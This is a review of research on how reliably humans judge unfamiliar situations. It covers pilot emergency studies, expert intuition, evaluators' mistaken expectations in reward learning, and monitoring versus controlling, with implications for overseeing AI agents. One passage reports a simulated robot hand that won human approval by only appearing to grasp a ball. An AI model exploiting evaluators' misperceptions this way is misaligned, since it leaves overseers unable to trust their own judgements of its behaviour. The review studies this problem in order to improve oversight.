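Pilots practise responding to rare emergencies. For *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this training carries over to unfamiliar situations by giving 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not practised.

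The emergencies were a stall, in which the wings lose lift, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the pilots also took longer to respond to the events that surprised them. Their perfect results on the practised versions show that they knew the procedures. Geven's explanation is that standard drills don't train pilots to recognise an emergency in its various forms, because the pilots know in advance what is coming.

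The unpractised emergencies were both unfamiliar and unexpected, and either factor could have caused the errors. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) separated the two by keeping the emergency the same. The researchers first had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from stalls and other dangerous positions in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. One time, they knew it was coming. The other time, they believed the experiment had moved on to a study of spatial disorientation, and the stall began while they were rating how sick they felt.

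The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. They had practised it only minutes earlier, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. Distraction may explain some of it, because the sickness scale drew their eyes away from the instruments. But the result shows that people can handle a familiar situation badly when they don't expect it, and some of the errors in the 747 experiment probably happened this way.

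Some forms of feedback suffer more than others because they expose evaluators to both surprise and unfamiliarity. A person who has to take over from a robot at short notice faces both. Someone who labels a recording can stop it and think, which should reduce the effect of surprise but doesn't give them the experience they lack.

In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure familiarity directly by giving trainee pilots unexpected faults in either a familiar single-engine aircraft or a less familiar twin-engine one. Those in the familiar aircraft flew better and were less anxious. But the groups were made up of different trainees, the twin-engine aircraft is harder to fly, and the urgent fault was a stall in the single-engine aircraft and an engine failure in the twin-engine one. The experiment therefore can't show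 how much of the difference was due to familiarity.

Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, suggest that pilots consider some examples of an emergency more typical than others, just as most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. People recognise typical examples faster. In a survey of 118 airline pilots, one group rated how typical various fuel problems were, from 1 to 9. A small imbalance between the tanks scored 6.47, a gradual fall in the predicted fuel on arrival scored 4.52, and a fuel leak scored 1.85. The other group rated unsafe landing approaches. Coming in too fast scored 5.76, and coming in with the engines idling scored 4.74.

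The survey also asked where the pilots had learned about these events. For fuel problems, 46 per cent named the simulator as their main source and 6 per cent named everyday flying. For unsafe approaches, 59 per cent named everyday flying and 18 per cent named the simulator. Clewley and Nixon see a risk in both sources, because simulator sessions may cover only one simple version of an event and everyday flying mostly provides typical ones. An evaluator who learns about robot failures from a short training video, or only from successful work with the robot, could have similar gaps.

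The survey measured opinions about events, not how well pilots recognise them. A pilot who knows fuel leaks well should still rate them as untypical because they are rare, just as people who call penguins untypical birds still know that they are birds. Accident investigations provide stronger evidence that unusual cases are hard to recognise. In 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 lost reliable speed readings and recognised neither that fault nor the stall that followed. Clewley and Nixon note that 13 other crews from five airlines had experienced similar faults. At least nine had misdiagnosed the problem or not diagnosed it at all, and none appeared to have used the correct procedure.

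### Practising for variety

Several of the researchers behind the 2017 stall experiment later tested whether a different kind of practice would prepare pilots better. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which most of them hardly knew. When one engine fails, the other pulls the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and ailerons, but below about 80 knots they are too weak, and adding power to the working engine makes the pull and roll worse.

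All the pilots practised the same kinds of fault for about half an hour. For ten of them, the faults came in a fixed order with few variations, and the researchers explained each one beforehand. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the faults and varied when they began, which engine failed and where the wind came from. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the fault after the first attempt. This second group took longer than the first to identify the faults during practice.

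In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, the rudder later stopped working properly, and the pilot had to land. None of the pilots had practised landing with these faults. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three of them responded by increasing power, which is usually sensible when an aircraft is flying too slowly but was harmful here.

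The benefit appears limited to situations that depended on what the pilots had practised. In a separate test, the speed indicator gave false readings, and the two groups took about equally long to notice. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught them how uneven power affects an aircraft rather than how to handle surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the test could have missed a small general benefit. It also took place soon after practice, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

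A trainer of evaluators could vary the robot's failures in the same way. Judging by the pilots, the evaluators might then look slower and less sure during training, even if they later did better in states they had not seen. A trainer who chose a method based on performance during the training sessions would probably choose the wrong one.

Research on *adaptive expertise* also finds that some professionals cope well with novelty. Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced the term in 1986 and distinguished it from routine expertise. Both kinds of expert have the same level of knowledge about their field and do equally well on familiar tasks. Routine experts struggle in unfamiliar situations, but adaptive experts soon recover because they understand why their methods work and when they don't apply.

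Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014), in *How experts deal with novel situations*, reviewed 21 studies. They found that adaptive experts, who cope well with unfamiliar problems, differ from routine experts in how they organise their knowledge, how they solve problems and use analogies, and what experience they have had. People also adapted better when they were responsible for developing their own solutions, in training or at work, and had their superiors' support.

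This research gives some grounds for optimism about human evaluators, but the concept of adaptive expertise is partly circular. If researchers identify adaptive experts by how well they handle new tasks, then adaptive experts handle new tasks well by definition. Some of the studies also relied on people's ratings of themselves or their colleagues. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues found little agreement on what makes a situation novel or how large a change adaptive experts can deal with. A test on familiar cases can't identify adaptive experts, since routine experts do just as well on it. To find evaluators who can judge unusual states, researchers would have to test them on unusual states with known answers.

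### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The surroundings must contain reliable cues to what is happening or what will follow, and the person must have had enough chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings meet the first condition because they usually show signs before they collapse. Share prices don't, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. The cues can be imperfect, since poker players can become skilled even though a good bet sometimes loses.

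The physical world of a robot mostly meets the first condition. A gripper that holds a cup too close to the rim will tend to drop it, whether or not anyone has seen this happen. Evaluators usually don't meet the second condition in unfamiliar states. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its protection against heat. The building still follows regular laws, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. Practice could fix this, but it would not help if there were no cues to learn from. That appears to be the case for long-term political forecasts, where experts with years of experience did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

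Experience can also mislead people if their own actions influence the feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. An evaluator who takes over from a robot can have a milder form of this problem. If they step in whenever the gripper tilts, and the task then succeeds, they may conclude that tilting leads to failure. They never see what the robot would have done if left alone, so they can't tell which takeovers were unnecessary.

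Evaluators' stated confidence is an unreliable guide to which of their judgements are weak. Correct and mistaken intuitions feel much the same, and Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality. For example, an evaluator who sees a cup standing upright in several camera views could become very sure that it is safe, even if none of the views shows the wet surface underneath.

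Expertise also tends to cover only parts of a profession. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the norm. Auditors can be skilled with figures such as unpaid invoices but much less so at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. It is hard for experts, and for anyone choosing them, to tell where their skill ends. This may be especially hard in robot teaching, where a robot can move between easy and unfamiliar states within seconds.

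Klein put more weight on experts' ability to notice that a case is unusual. Some doctors are good at realising that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness, and then search deliberately for the cause. This is compatible with the evidence on confidence, because people can notice that a case is odd without knowing whether their judgement of it is correct. Asking evaluators whether a state looks familiar may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are of their answer, but it would not help when a state wrongly looks familiar, as Saariluoma's chess problems did to his players.

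### Judging instead of performing

Most of these experiments asked people to recall something or to act. The chess players chose their own moves, and the pilots flew the aircraft themselves rather than monitoring an autopilot. Evaluators of AI agents mostly judge the agents' actions, so their judgments could be more or less accurate than their own performance in the same situation would suggest.

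One reason to expect better accuracy is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky", but everyone accepts it as soon as they hear it. If an agent makes the better move in a position designed to mislead, the evaluator doesn't have to think of it, which may make the familiar move less tempting. None of the chess experiments tested this. Researchers could do so by showing the same positions to two groups of players, asking one group to choose a move and the other to compare the familiar move with the best one.

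Other research on professional judgement is less encouraging. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army by watching them in field tests and interviewing them. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. His task was similar to watching an agent in a few trial runs and predicting how it will behave in use. But people's careers may be much harder to predict than a robot's next movement, so the example is better evidence about such an evaluator's confidence than about their accuracy.

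Inconsistent judgements can still be useful for training. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether each of 861 patients with known diagnoses was psychotic or neurotic. He built a simple statistical model of each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A clinician might judge the same patient differently on different days, whereas the model applied that clinician's usual rule every time. For the same reason, an agent trained on human labels can be more accurate than the people who labelled its data, though it will still copy their systematic mistakes.

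Experts can also need help to recognise a good answer. Kahneman and Klein note that the chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but could see were right once someone had led them through the idea. Evaluators watching a robot usually get no such explanation.

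## Mistaken expectations about the agent and its surroundings

An evaluator who wants the right result can still approve the wrong action if their *internal model*, their own expectation of what will follow from an action, is mistaken. For example, someone who wants a cup to reach the shelf intact may approve of a robot lifting it straight away if they don't realise how slippery a wet cup is. Evaluators can also have mistaken expectations about the agent itself, such as how well it usually behaves and what it will do next.

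### How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong judgement

A person's estimate of how good action a is in state s can be written as

Q_H(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the expected reward from the next state s′ onwards, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. E is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in the person's internal model. The true value, Q(s, a), uses the real probabilities.

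If the person is right about r and V, their error comes only from the probabilities, and

|Q_H(s, a) − Q(s, a)| ≤ γ × (V_max − V_min) × d.

The last factor, d, is the *total variation distance* between the person's prediction and the real probabilities. It is the smallest share of probability that has to move between outcomes to turn one into the other. At worst, all of it moves between the best next state and the worst, which changes the average value by d times the difference between their values.

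Suppose a robot is about to lift a wet cup. The next state is worth 10 if the grip holds and 0 if the cup falls. The evaluator thinks the grip has a 90 per cent chance of holding, but the real chance is 40 per cent, so d is 0.5. With γ at 0.9 and no immediate reward, the evaluator values lifting at 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, while its true value is 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6. The error of 4.5 is the largest that the bound allows. If the robot could dry the cup first, for an immediate reward of −2, and then be sure of its grip, that would be worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The evaluator would still prefer lifting straight away, although drying the cup first is worth almost twice as much.

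The bound covers a single wrong prediction. If the person uses the same mistaken model for every later step, V will also be wrong, and the bound becomes 1/(1 − γ) times as large (ten times in this example), where d is now the largest distance in any state. But a wrong prediction does no harm if the predicted and actual outcomes are equally good, such as the cup ending up on the left or the right of the shelf.

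People correct their predictions by seeing what happens. Someone who had watched 25 lifts of a wet cup and estimated the success rate from how often the grip held would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate. Someone who has only handled dry cups may keep expecting the grip to hold 90 per cent of the time, however many dry cups they handle. They would correct this expectation by lifting wet cups themselves, but not by giving retrospective labels.

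### Inferring what people expect from how they act

If trainers knew what a person wrongly expected, they could allow for it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer such expectations from the person's actions. A player who keeps crashing a spacecraft in a video game probably doesn't want to crash, but may be acting sensibly for a game with weaker gravity. People do make mistakes of this kind. In a classic study of how people judge the paths of moving objects, participants tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

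The method works as follows:

1. A person attempts several tasks whose goals the researchers know, such as landing at different sites.
2. The computer assumes that the person picks action a with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where Q is the action's value under the person's internal model. Actions that look better to the person are more likely, but the person sometimes picks others.
3. The computer searches for the internal model that makes the observed actions most likely.
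4. It uses that model to interpret what the person is trying to do in new tasks.

One task is not enough to identify a person's internal model, because a model in which every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. Several tasks with different goals rule out this explanation, since the same action can't lead straight to every goal.

In one simulation, an artificial user believed that arrow keys set the speed of a moving point, when they actually sped it up or slowed it down. The user kept overshooting the target, and the method identified the mistaken belief. In another, artificial users moved around a grid with their direction buttons mixed up. The method found the mix-up much more easily when it was the same in every square than when it varied. The difficulty with varying errors is a concern for unfamiliar states, where a person's predictions may go wrong in ways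 they don't elsewhere.

Twelve people played a spacecraft landing game for 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Their actions would have suited a slower game with weaker forces. In the rounds with help, the program worked out where a player expected an action to take the craft and chose the action that would really take it there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

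This doesn't prove that the players had mistaken beliefs. They may have understood the physics but reacted too slowly, which could also make them play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people who know how something works may plan with a simpler model of it because that takes less effort. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably make the game easier for anyone.

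The method assumes that the researchers know the person's goals in the training tasks and how the world really works, that the person's internal model stays the same, and that the person acts almost optimally given their beliefs. A simulator can show how the world works in any state, but if a player never reaches a state, the researchers have no actions from which to infer what the player expects there. In the game, they therefore assumed that the same seven settings, such as engine power and game speed, described the player's beliefs in every state. This assumption suits a general mistake about gravity, but not a mistake someone makes only about wet cups.

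### Separating goals from expectations

Mistaken expectations also affect comparisons between clips of behaviour, because people consider what will happen after each clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In clip A it takes one step left, away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge may prefer A as a short cut. A learner that uses the correct map of the grid, and treats the person's choice as based on the same map, will infer that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

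Their solution is to assume that people score a clip as

score = rewards during the clip + V(final state),

where V is what the person expects to gain afterwards. The learner estimates both parts from the person's choices. V absorbs the false hope about the left edge, and the learner then ignores V and plans with the rewards and its own knowledge of the grid.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that this recovers the person's goals if a reward function can express them and if all the person's choices follow from one consistent picture of the future. The picture may be wrong, but within it, the state in which a clip ends must not affect what happens in the long run. Someone who thinks that only one of the two clips leaves the robot permanently broken would violate this condition. People guessing about unfamiliar states may also change their expectations from one comparison to the next. A trainer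 could look for contradictions by repeating comparisons, but finding none wouldn't show that the conditions hold.

*RENEW* (2026) uses people's expectations to correct a computer's model of the world. A person asked which simulated run is better may choose one in which the robot passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal faster, but will reject that run if asked which is more plausible. The method depends on people's expectations being correct. That is a safe assumption for walls, since even infants expect objects to be solid, but less safe for anything that depends on inertia.

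### Feedback relative to past behaviour

People also judge an action by what they have come to expect from the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, participants used a slider to reward or punish the dog, and the researchers recorded each response as a number from −50 to 50.

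The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright dog's route, and the researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that route.

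| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants mostly rewarded the step if the dog had been bad before and punished it otherwise. Responses in the bad group differed significantly from those in both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. These responses would be contradictory for an algorithm designed on the assumption that an action earns the same feedback every time.

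MacGlashan and colleagues explain the feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is now what the agent would achieve by behaving as it usually does. Suppose the long route is worth 6, the shortest permitted route 8 and the route through the green squares 2. Taking the long route then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a bad dog and 6 − 8 = −2 for a good one.

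The advantage is zero for a dog that always takes the long route, yet participants clearly punished it. They may have expected the dog to improve after two rounds of training. If so, their feedback depended on how they thought the dog learned as well as on how it had behaved.

COACH, a training method, treats the trainer's feedback as an advantage, meaning a measure of how much better or worse an action is than what the agent's current policy would do on average, and uses it to adjust that policy directly. A small wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, trained by one of the method's developers. The proof that COACH works assumes that the feedback reflects the robot's current policy, but in practice the trainer has to guess the policy from what the robot does.

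When the robot reaches a state for the first time, the trainer has little basis for guessing what it will do. They may praise a clumsy escape from a corner only because they expected the robot to stay stuck. The assumption that the trainer guesses correctly is easier to check than most. Even in an unfamiliar state, researchers could ask the trainer what the robot will do before it moves, then compare the answer with the robot's policy.

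### Expecting too much of the agent

An action that suits a skilled agent may be dangerous for a less skilled one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who assumes that the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it steers less than perfectly. The researchers also changed study participants' preferences by influencing their beliefs about what the agent could do.

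Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should generally judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training, not by what a perfect agent could do. But nobody knows those abilities in advance, and they depend partly on the preferences that evaluators give. Dandekar and colleagues present the ideal belief about the agent's abilities as a theoretical reference point and don't propose estimating it in practice. An evaluator can't check this belief in an unfamiliar state, although a trainer can test the finished agent there later.

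Teachers may also misjudge what an agent has learned so far. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, simulated teachers who showed a robot how to sort objects into three bins. Without feedback from the robot, the teachers greatly overestimated its ability, even when it lacked information it needed to learn the task. They judged it much more accurately when it indicated, for each object, which bin it expected them to choose. Tests with people also showed that such feedback can improve teachers' estimates. But the feedback covers only the objects the teacher picks up, so the teacher must still guess how the robot would handle others.

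### Generalising from a language model's answers

People who use a language model see only a few of its answers and have to guess how well it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 participant responses, using questions from 79 tasks.

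For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. To find pairs that did, the researchers trained software to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change in 46 per cent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. For example, people who saw a model fail an easy question tended to lower their expectations for a harder one, but success on the easy question made little difference.

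Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight language models. Each comparison received a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is how likely the person thought a correct answer was, and α is how much the model's wrong answers count relative to its right ones. The researchers rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, so people's expectations fitted it best. With α at 99, which represents someone who uses a model only when at least 99 per cent sure that it is right, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379. The highest, 0.392, went to Alpaca, a much smaller model.

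The researchers conclude that a capable model's correct answers can make people too confident about its other answers. One model, Llama-2, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic, which would be surprising in a person. However, the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the expectations in this comparison were the software's predictions. The language models are also old, and people's expectations may have changed since then.

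*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people mistakenly project their own choices onto AI. Participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than the AI's.

An evaluator who checks the easy parts of a long piece of work may guess from them whether the hard parts are right. To correct for this guess, a trainer needs to know what the evaluator expected and whether the hard parts were right. The trainer can always ask what the evaluator expected. But Vafa and colleagues could identify wrong expectations only because their questions had known answers, and unfamiliar work often has none.

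### Modelling what the evaluator thinks happened

Evaluators can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the approval to the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. The approval would then teach the robot to grasp the ball rather than to place its hand in front of it.

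They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw:

true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much the person values it)

feedback = sum of (how far the person believes each feature is present × how much they value it)

Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 3 and a security flaw at −5. They rate a valid program at 3 because they miss its flaw. A trainer who knows they missed it can attribute the whole rating to validity. But the rating then gives no information about how the evaluator values flaws, and a learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes them.

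If the evaluator also rates a valid program whose flaw they do notice, they give it 3 − 5 = −2. The trainer can then work out that a flaw is worth −5, and that the earlier program, whose flaw the evaluator missed, also has a true value of −2. In general, evaluators don't have to recognise a problem every time, but they must sometimes recognise each kind of problem that can occur.

The trainer still has to know what the evaluator believed about each program. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representation of what really happened, together with a version of the model adapted to represent what the evaluator believes. They propose three ways to make the adapted version: show the model only what the evaluator saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Their "most precarious assumption" is that such a version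 can be built. One reason for doubt is that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. Their work is theoretical, and they have not tested the proposal on people.

Whether a trainer can check the adapted version depends on why the evaluator went wrong. If the evaluator couldn't see the gap between the hand and the ball, the trainer can confirm this from the camera's position, even in a state nobody has met before. If the evaluator saw everything but didn't understand it, the trainer has to find out what the evaluator believed. Asking works for features the evaluator can name, and deliberately adding flaws to programs shows which flaws the evaluator misses. But the trainer can only add kinds of flaw they already know about.

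A wrong guess about the evaluator's beliefs can also spoil good feedback. Suppose the evaluator noticed an apparent flaw and correctly judged it harmless, but the trainer's software treats their rating as if they had missed it. The software would then change a rating that was already right.

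## Judging by doing and judging by watching

*Hands-on evaluation* means judging during or after taking part in a task, for example by using a system or carrying out its proposals. *Observational evaluation* means judging from a video, a transcript or a finished product without taking part. In the robot study by Laskey and colleagues, students who watched videos of their own runs could not reliably reproduce the commands they had just given. Psychologists began comparing taking part with watching decades earlier, when autopilots were changing the pilot's job from flying the aircraft to monitoring it.

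### Noticing that a system responds differently

*The Internal Model*, by Kessel and Wickens, describes an experiment from the late 1970s in which some students used a stick to keep a cursor on a target that moved around a screen. Other students watched an autopilot do this, with a delay and small errors like a person's. From time to time the cursor began to respond differently, and the students had to press a trigger as soon as they noticed.

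Leaving out constants of scale, the cursor followed the rule

cursor speed = (1 − a) × stick position + a × (stick position added up over time).

Normally a was 0.3, and at each change it jumped to 0.9. If someone moves the stick from 0 to 1 and holds it there with a at 0.3, the cursor starts at a speed of 0.7 and reaches 1.6 after three seconds. With a at 0.9, it starts at only 0.1 but reaches 2.8. The altered cursor starts more slowly but accelerates faster, so the person has to correct it earlier.

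The 18 students spent three days in one role and then three more in the same role or the other one. One group controlled the cursor and then monitored it, another monitored and then controlled, and a third only monitored. The first day in each role was for practice, and it included demonstrations of the change. Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed into a single score:

score = 10A − t.

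Here t is the average detection time in seconds, and A measures accuracy, taking false alarms into account, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Someone who guesses and takes five seconds scores 0, and someone who is always right and responds instantly would score 10.

Students who controlled the cursor detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored it. The students swapped roles for the second half of the experiment, and those now controlling the cursor again had an advantage, though a smaller one.

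Students who had controlled first were also better at monitoring than students who were monitoring for the first time. Extra time with the equipment doesn't explain this, because the group that only monitored gained no measurable benefit from its first three days. Students who had monitored first had an advantage on their first day of being tested as controllers, but it had disappeared by the second day, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. With six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting benefit.

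### Bodily feedback and a better internal model

The controllers may have had an advantage because they could feel a change as well as see it. When the cursor starts to respond differently, people move the stick faster to compensate, and they can sense this movement in their hand and arm. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, looked for evidence of this in an earlier experiment with five student pilots who took both roles. When the students were controlling, their detections built up quickly in the first second or so after a change and more slowly after that. When they were monitoring, there was no such change in rate.

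Wickens and Kessel think the early detections came from bodily feedback, which soon faded. By then the students had begun to adapt to the new response, so the cursor's errors on the screen were smaller than under the autopilot, which didn't adapt. A person at the controls therefore gets an extra clue early on, but their own corrections may later make the problem harder to see.

The results for the five students fit this account. With no other task to do, they caught an average of 48 per cent of the changes when controlling and 69 per cent when monitoring, with similar false-alarm rates of 12 and 14 per cent. The gap in detection is larger than Wickens and Kessel suggest when they describe controlling as much faster and only slightly less accurate.

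A later test weakened the explanation based on bodily feedback. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, reports that Kessel and Wickens expected people to do worse with a joystick that offered no resistance, but people did no worse. This suggests that the force on the hand matters little. It doesn't rule out bodily feedback altogether, because people can sense where their hand is even when nothing pushes back.

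The other explanation is that controlling gives people a better internal model of the system. A controller knows which command they gave, can compare it with the cursor's response, and can move the stick to test a suspicion. A monitor sees the cursor move but has to guess how much of the movement came from the autopilot's command and how much from a random disturbance. Former controllers still did better when they switched to monitoring and had no stick movements to feel, which supports this explanation. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), a journal article on the same research, also reports that these monitors relied on different visual cues from monitors who had never controlled.

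One comparison fits this explanation less well. The five student pilots had practised both roles, so their experience of controlling should have helped them monitor. Yet they monitored no better than students in the later experiment who had never controlled. The gap between the roles was about five times as large in the later experiment because students who practised only controlling became better controllers than the student pilots. Kessel and Wickens suggest that mixed practice had taught the student pilots to rely too much on what they saw while controlling. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but it suggests that alternating between the roles may work less well than learning to control first.

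People are slower to notice a change in a display when moving the stick has no effect. *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) describes an experiment in which some participants thought they were controlling a display but were watching a replay of someone else's run. People with real control noticed a change after about one second. People with a disconnected stick took about 50 per cent longer, and people who only watched took three to five times as long. In a further experiment, the stick stopped working two seconds before the change, and people did about as badly as when they only watched. Ross and colleagues' drone pilots were in a similar position when their joystick commands served only as labels.

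### When watching works better

Experiments in flight simulators gave the opposite result. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, had 15 professional pilots land a simulated airliner without seeing the runway. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its up-and-down movement, both or neither. Pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot controlled the affected movement than when they controlled it themselves. Gawron notes that they missed failures only in movements they were controlling by hand.

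Monitoring was also less work for the pilots, which probably helped. But Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload and role, and role had the dominant effect. Wickens and Kessel tested workload more directly by giving their student pilots a second tracking task for the other hand. The students then detected changes less well in both roles, but they were still faster when controlling. A heavier workload alone therefore doesn't explain why the airline pilots did better when monitoring.

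The type of failure probably matters more. In the cursor experiments, the system began to respond differently to commands, so a controller had to change how they moved the stick. In the landing experiment, the aircraft gradually drifted off course but responded to the controls as before. Wickens and Kessel point out that a pilot could correct this drift without changing how they flew, so flying by hand gave the pilot little extra information about it. Flying by hand still took up attention the pilot could have used to check the instruments.

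Gawron quotes William Rouse's rule that controlling a system helps people detect a failure if it provides cues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to notice those cues. Otherwise, it only adds work. For example, an evaluator might detect a robot's loose wrist joint sooner by driving the arm, because the arm would respond oddly to commands. If the robot is carrying a cup to the wrong shelf, the joint works normally, so driving the arm would give no cue to the mistake and the evaluator would probably do better to watch.

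Reducing people's workload doesn't always make them better monitors. In research by Parasuraman and colleagues that Gawron reviews, people did two tasks by hand and also had to detect engine faults. Those who handled the engine task themselves detected 70 per cent of the faults, while those who monitored an automated system doing it detected less than 40 per cent. In another of their experiments, people missed more of the automation's failures when the automation was more reliable. Evaluators may similarly become less alert as an agent improves.

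More recent results are mixed. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft, flying both by hand and on autopilot. In some flights one engine gradually lost power, and in others ice built up and made the nose rise. The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. Most noticed it from the aircraft rolling or turning when they flew by hand, and from the engine gauge when they used autopilot.

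No gauge showed the ice. The pilots noticed it after an average of 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On autopilot, eight of the 20 noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. The two flying by hand seem to have corrected the rising nose without realising that anything was wrong, much as Wickens and Kessel's account would predict.

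In this simulator, the control column moved whenever the autopilot acted. Pilots who rested their hands on it noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds earlier than those who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may already have been more careful. But the result suggests a possible compromise for evaluators of robots, who could hold a controller that moves with the robot's commands without having to steer.

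### Judging an agent during or after a conversation

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) compared hands-on and observational evaluation of AI agents. The agents operated in a simulated house, where a person could ask them to lift a toy or say what colour a chair was. In live evaluation, a person spent five minutes with an agent, gave it three or four instructions on average and judged how it did. Each agent took part in about 2,200 of these sessions, or more than 180 hours of human time.

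For the cheaper, offline method, the researchers chose 160 scenes from recordings of two people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

1. The computer replays a scene up to a chosen moment, for example when one person has just asked the other to touch a candle with a pillow.
2. The agent takes over from the person who was following the instruction and acts alone for a fixed time.
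3. The computer repeats this ten times for each scene, for a total of 1,600 attempts per agent.
4. People watch videos of the attempts and mark the moment when the agent first succeeds or fails.

The offline method needed less than a sixth of the human time and ranked the agents much as live evaluation did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). Tasks scored by software reached 0.64, and a measure of how well each agent predicted recorded human actions reached 0.46. Watching can be a good substitute for interacting when the aim is to find the better of two agents. The judges' question was easy, which helped. They could usually see whether the pillow had touched the right candle, and they were right almost 90 per cent of the time on attempts with known answers.

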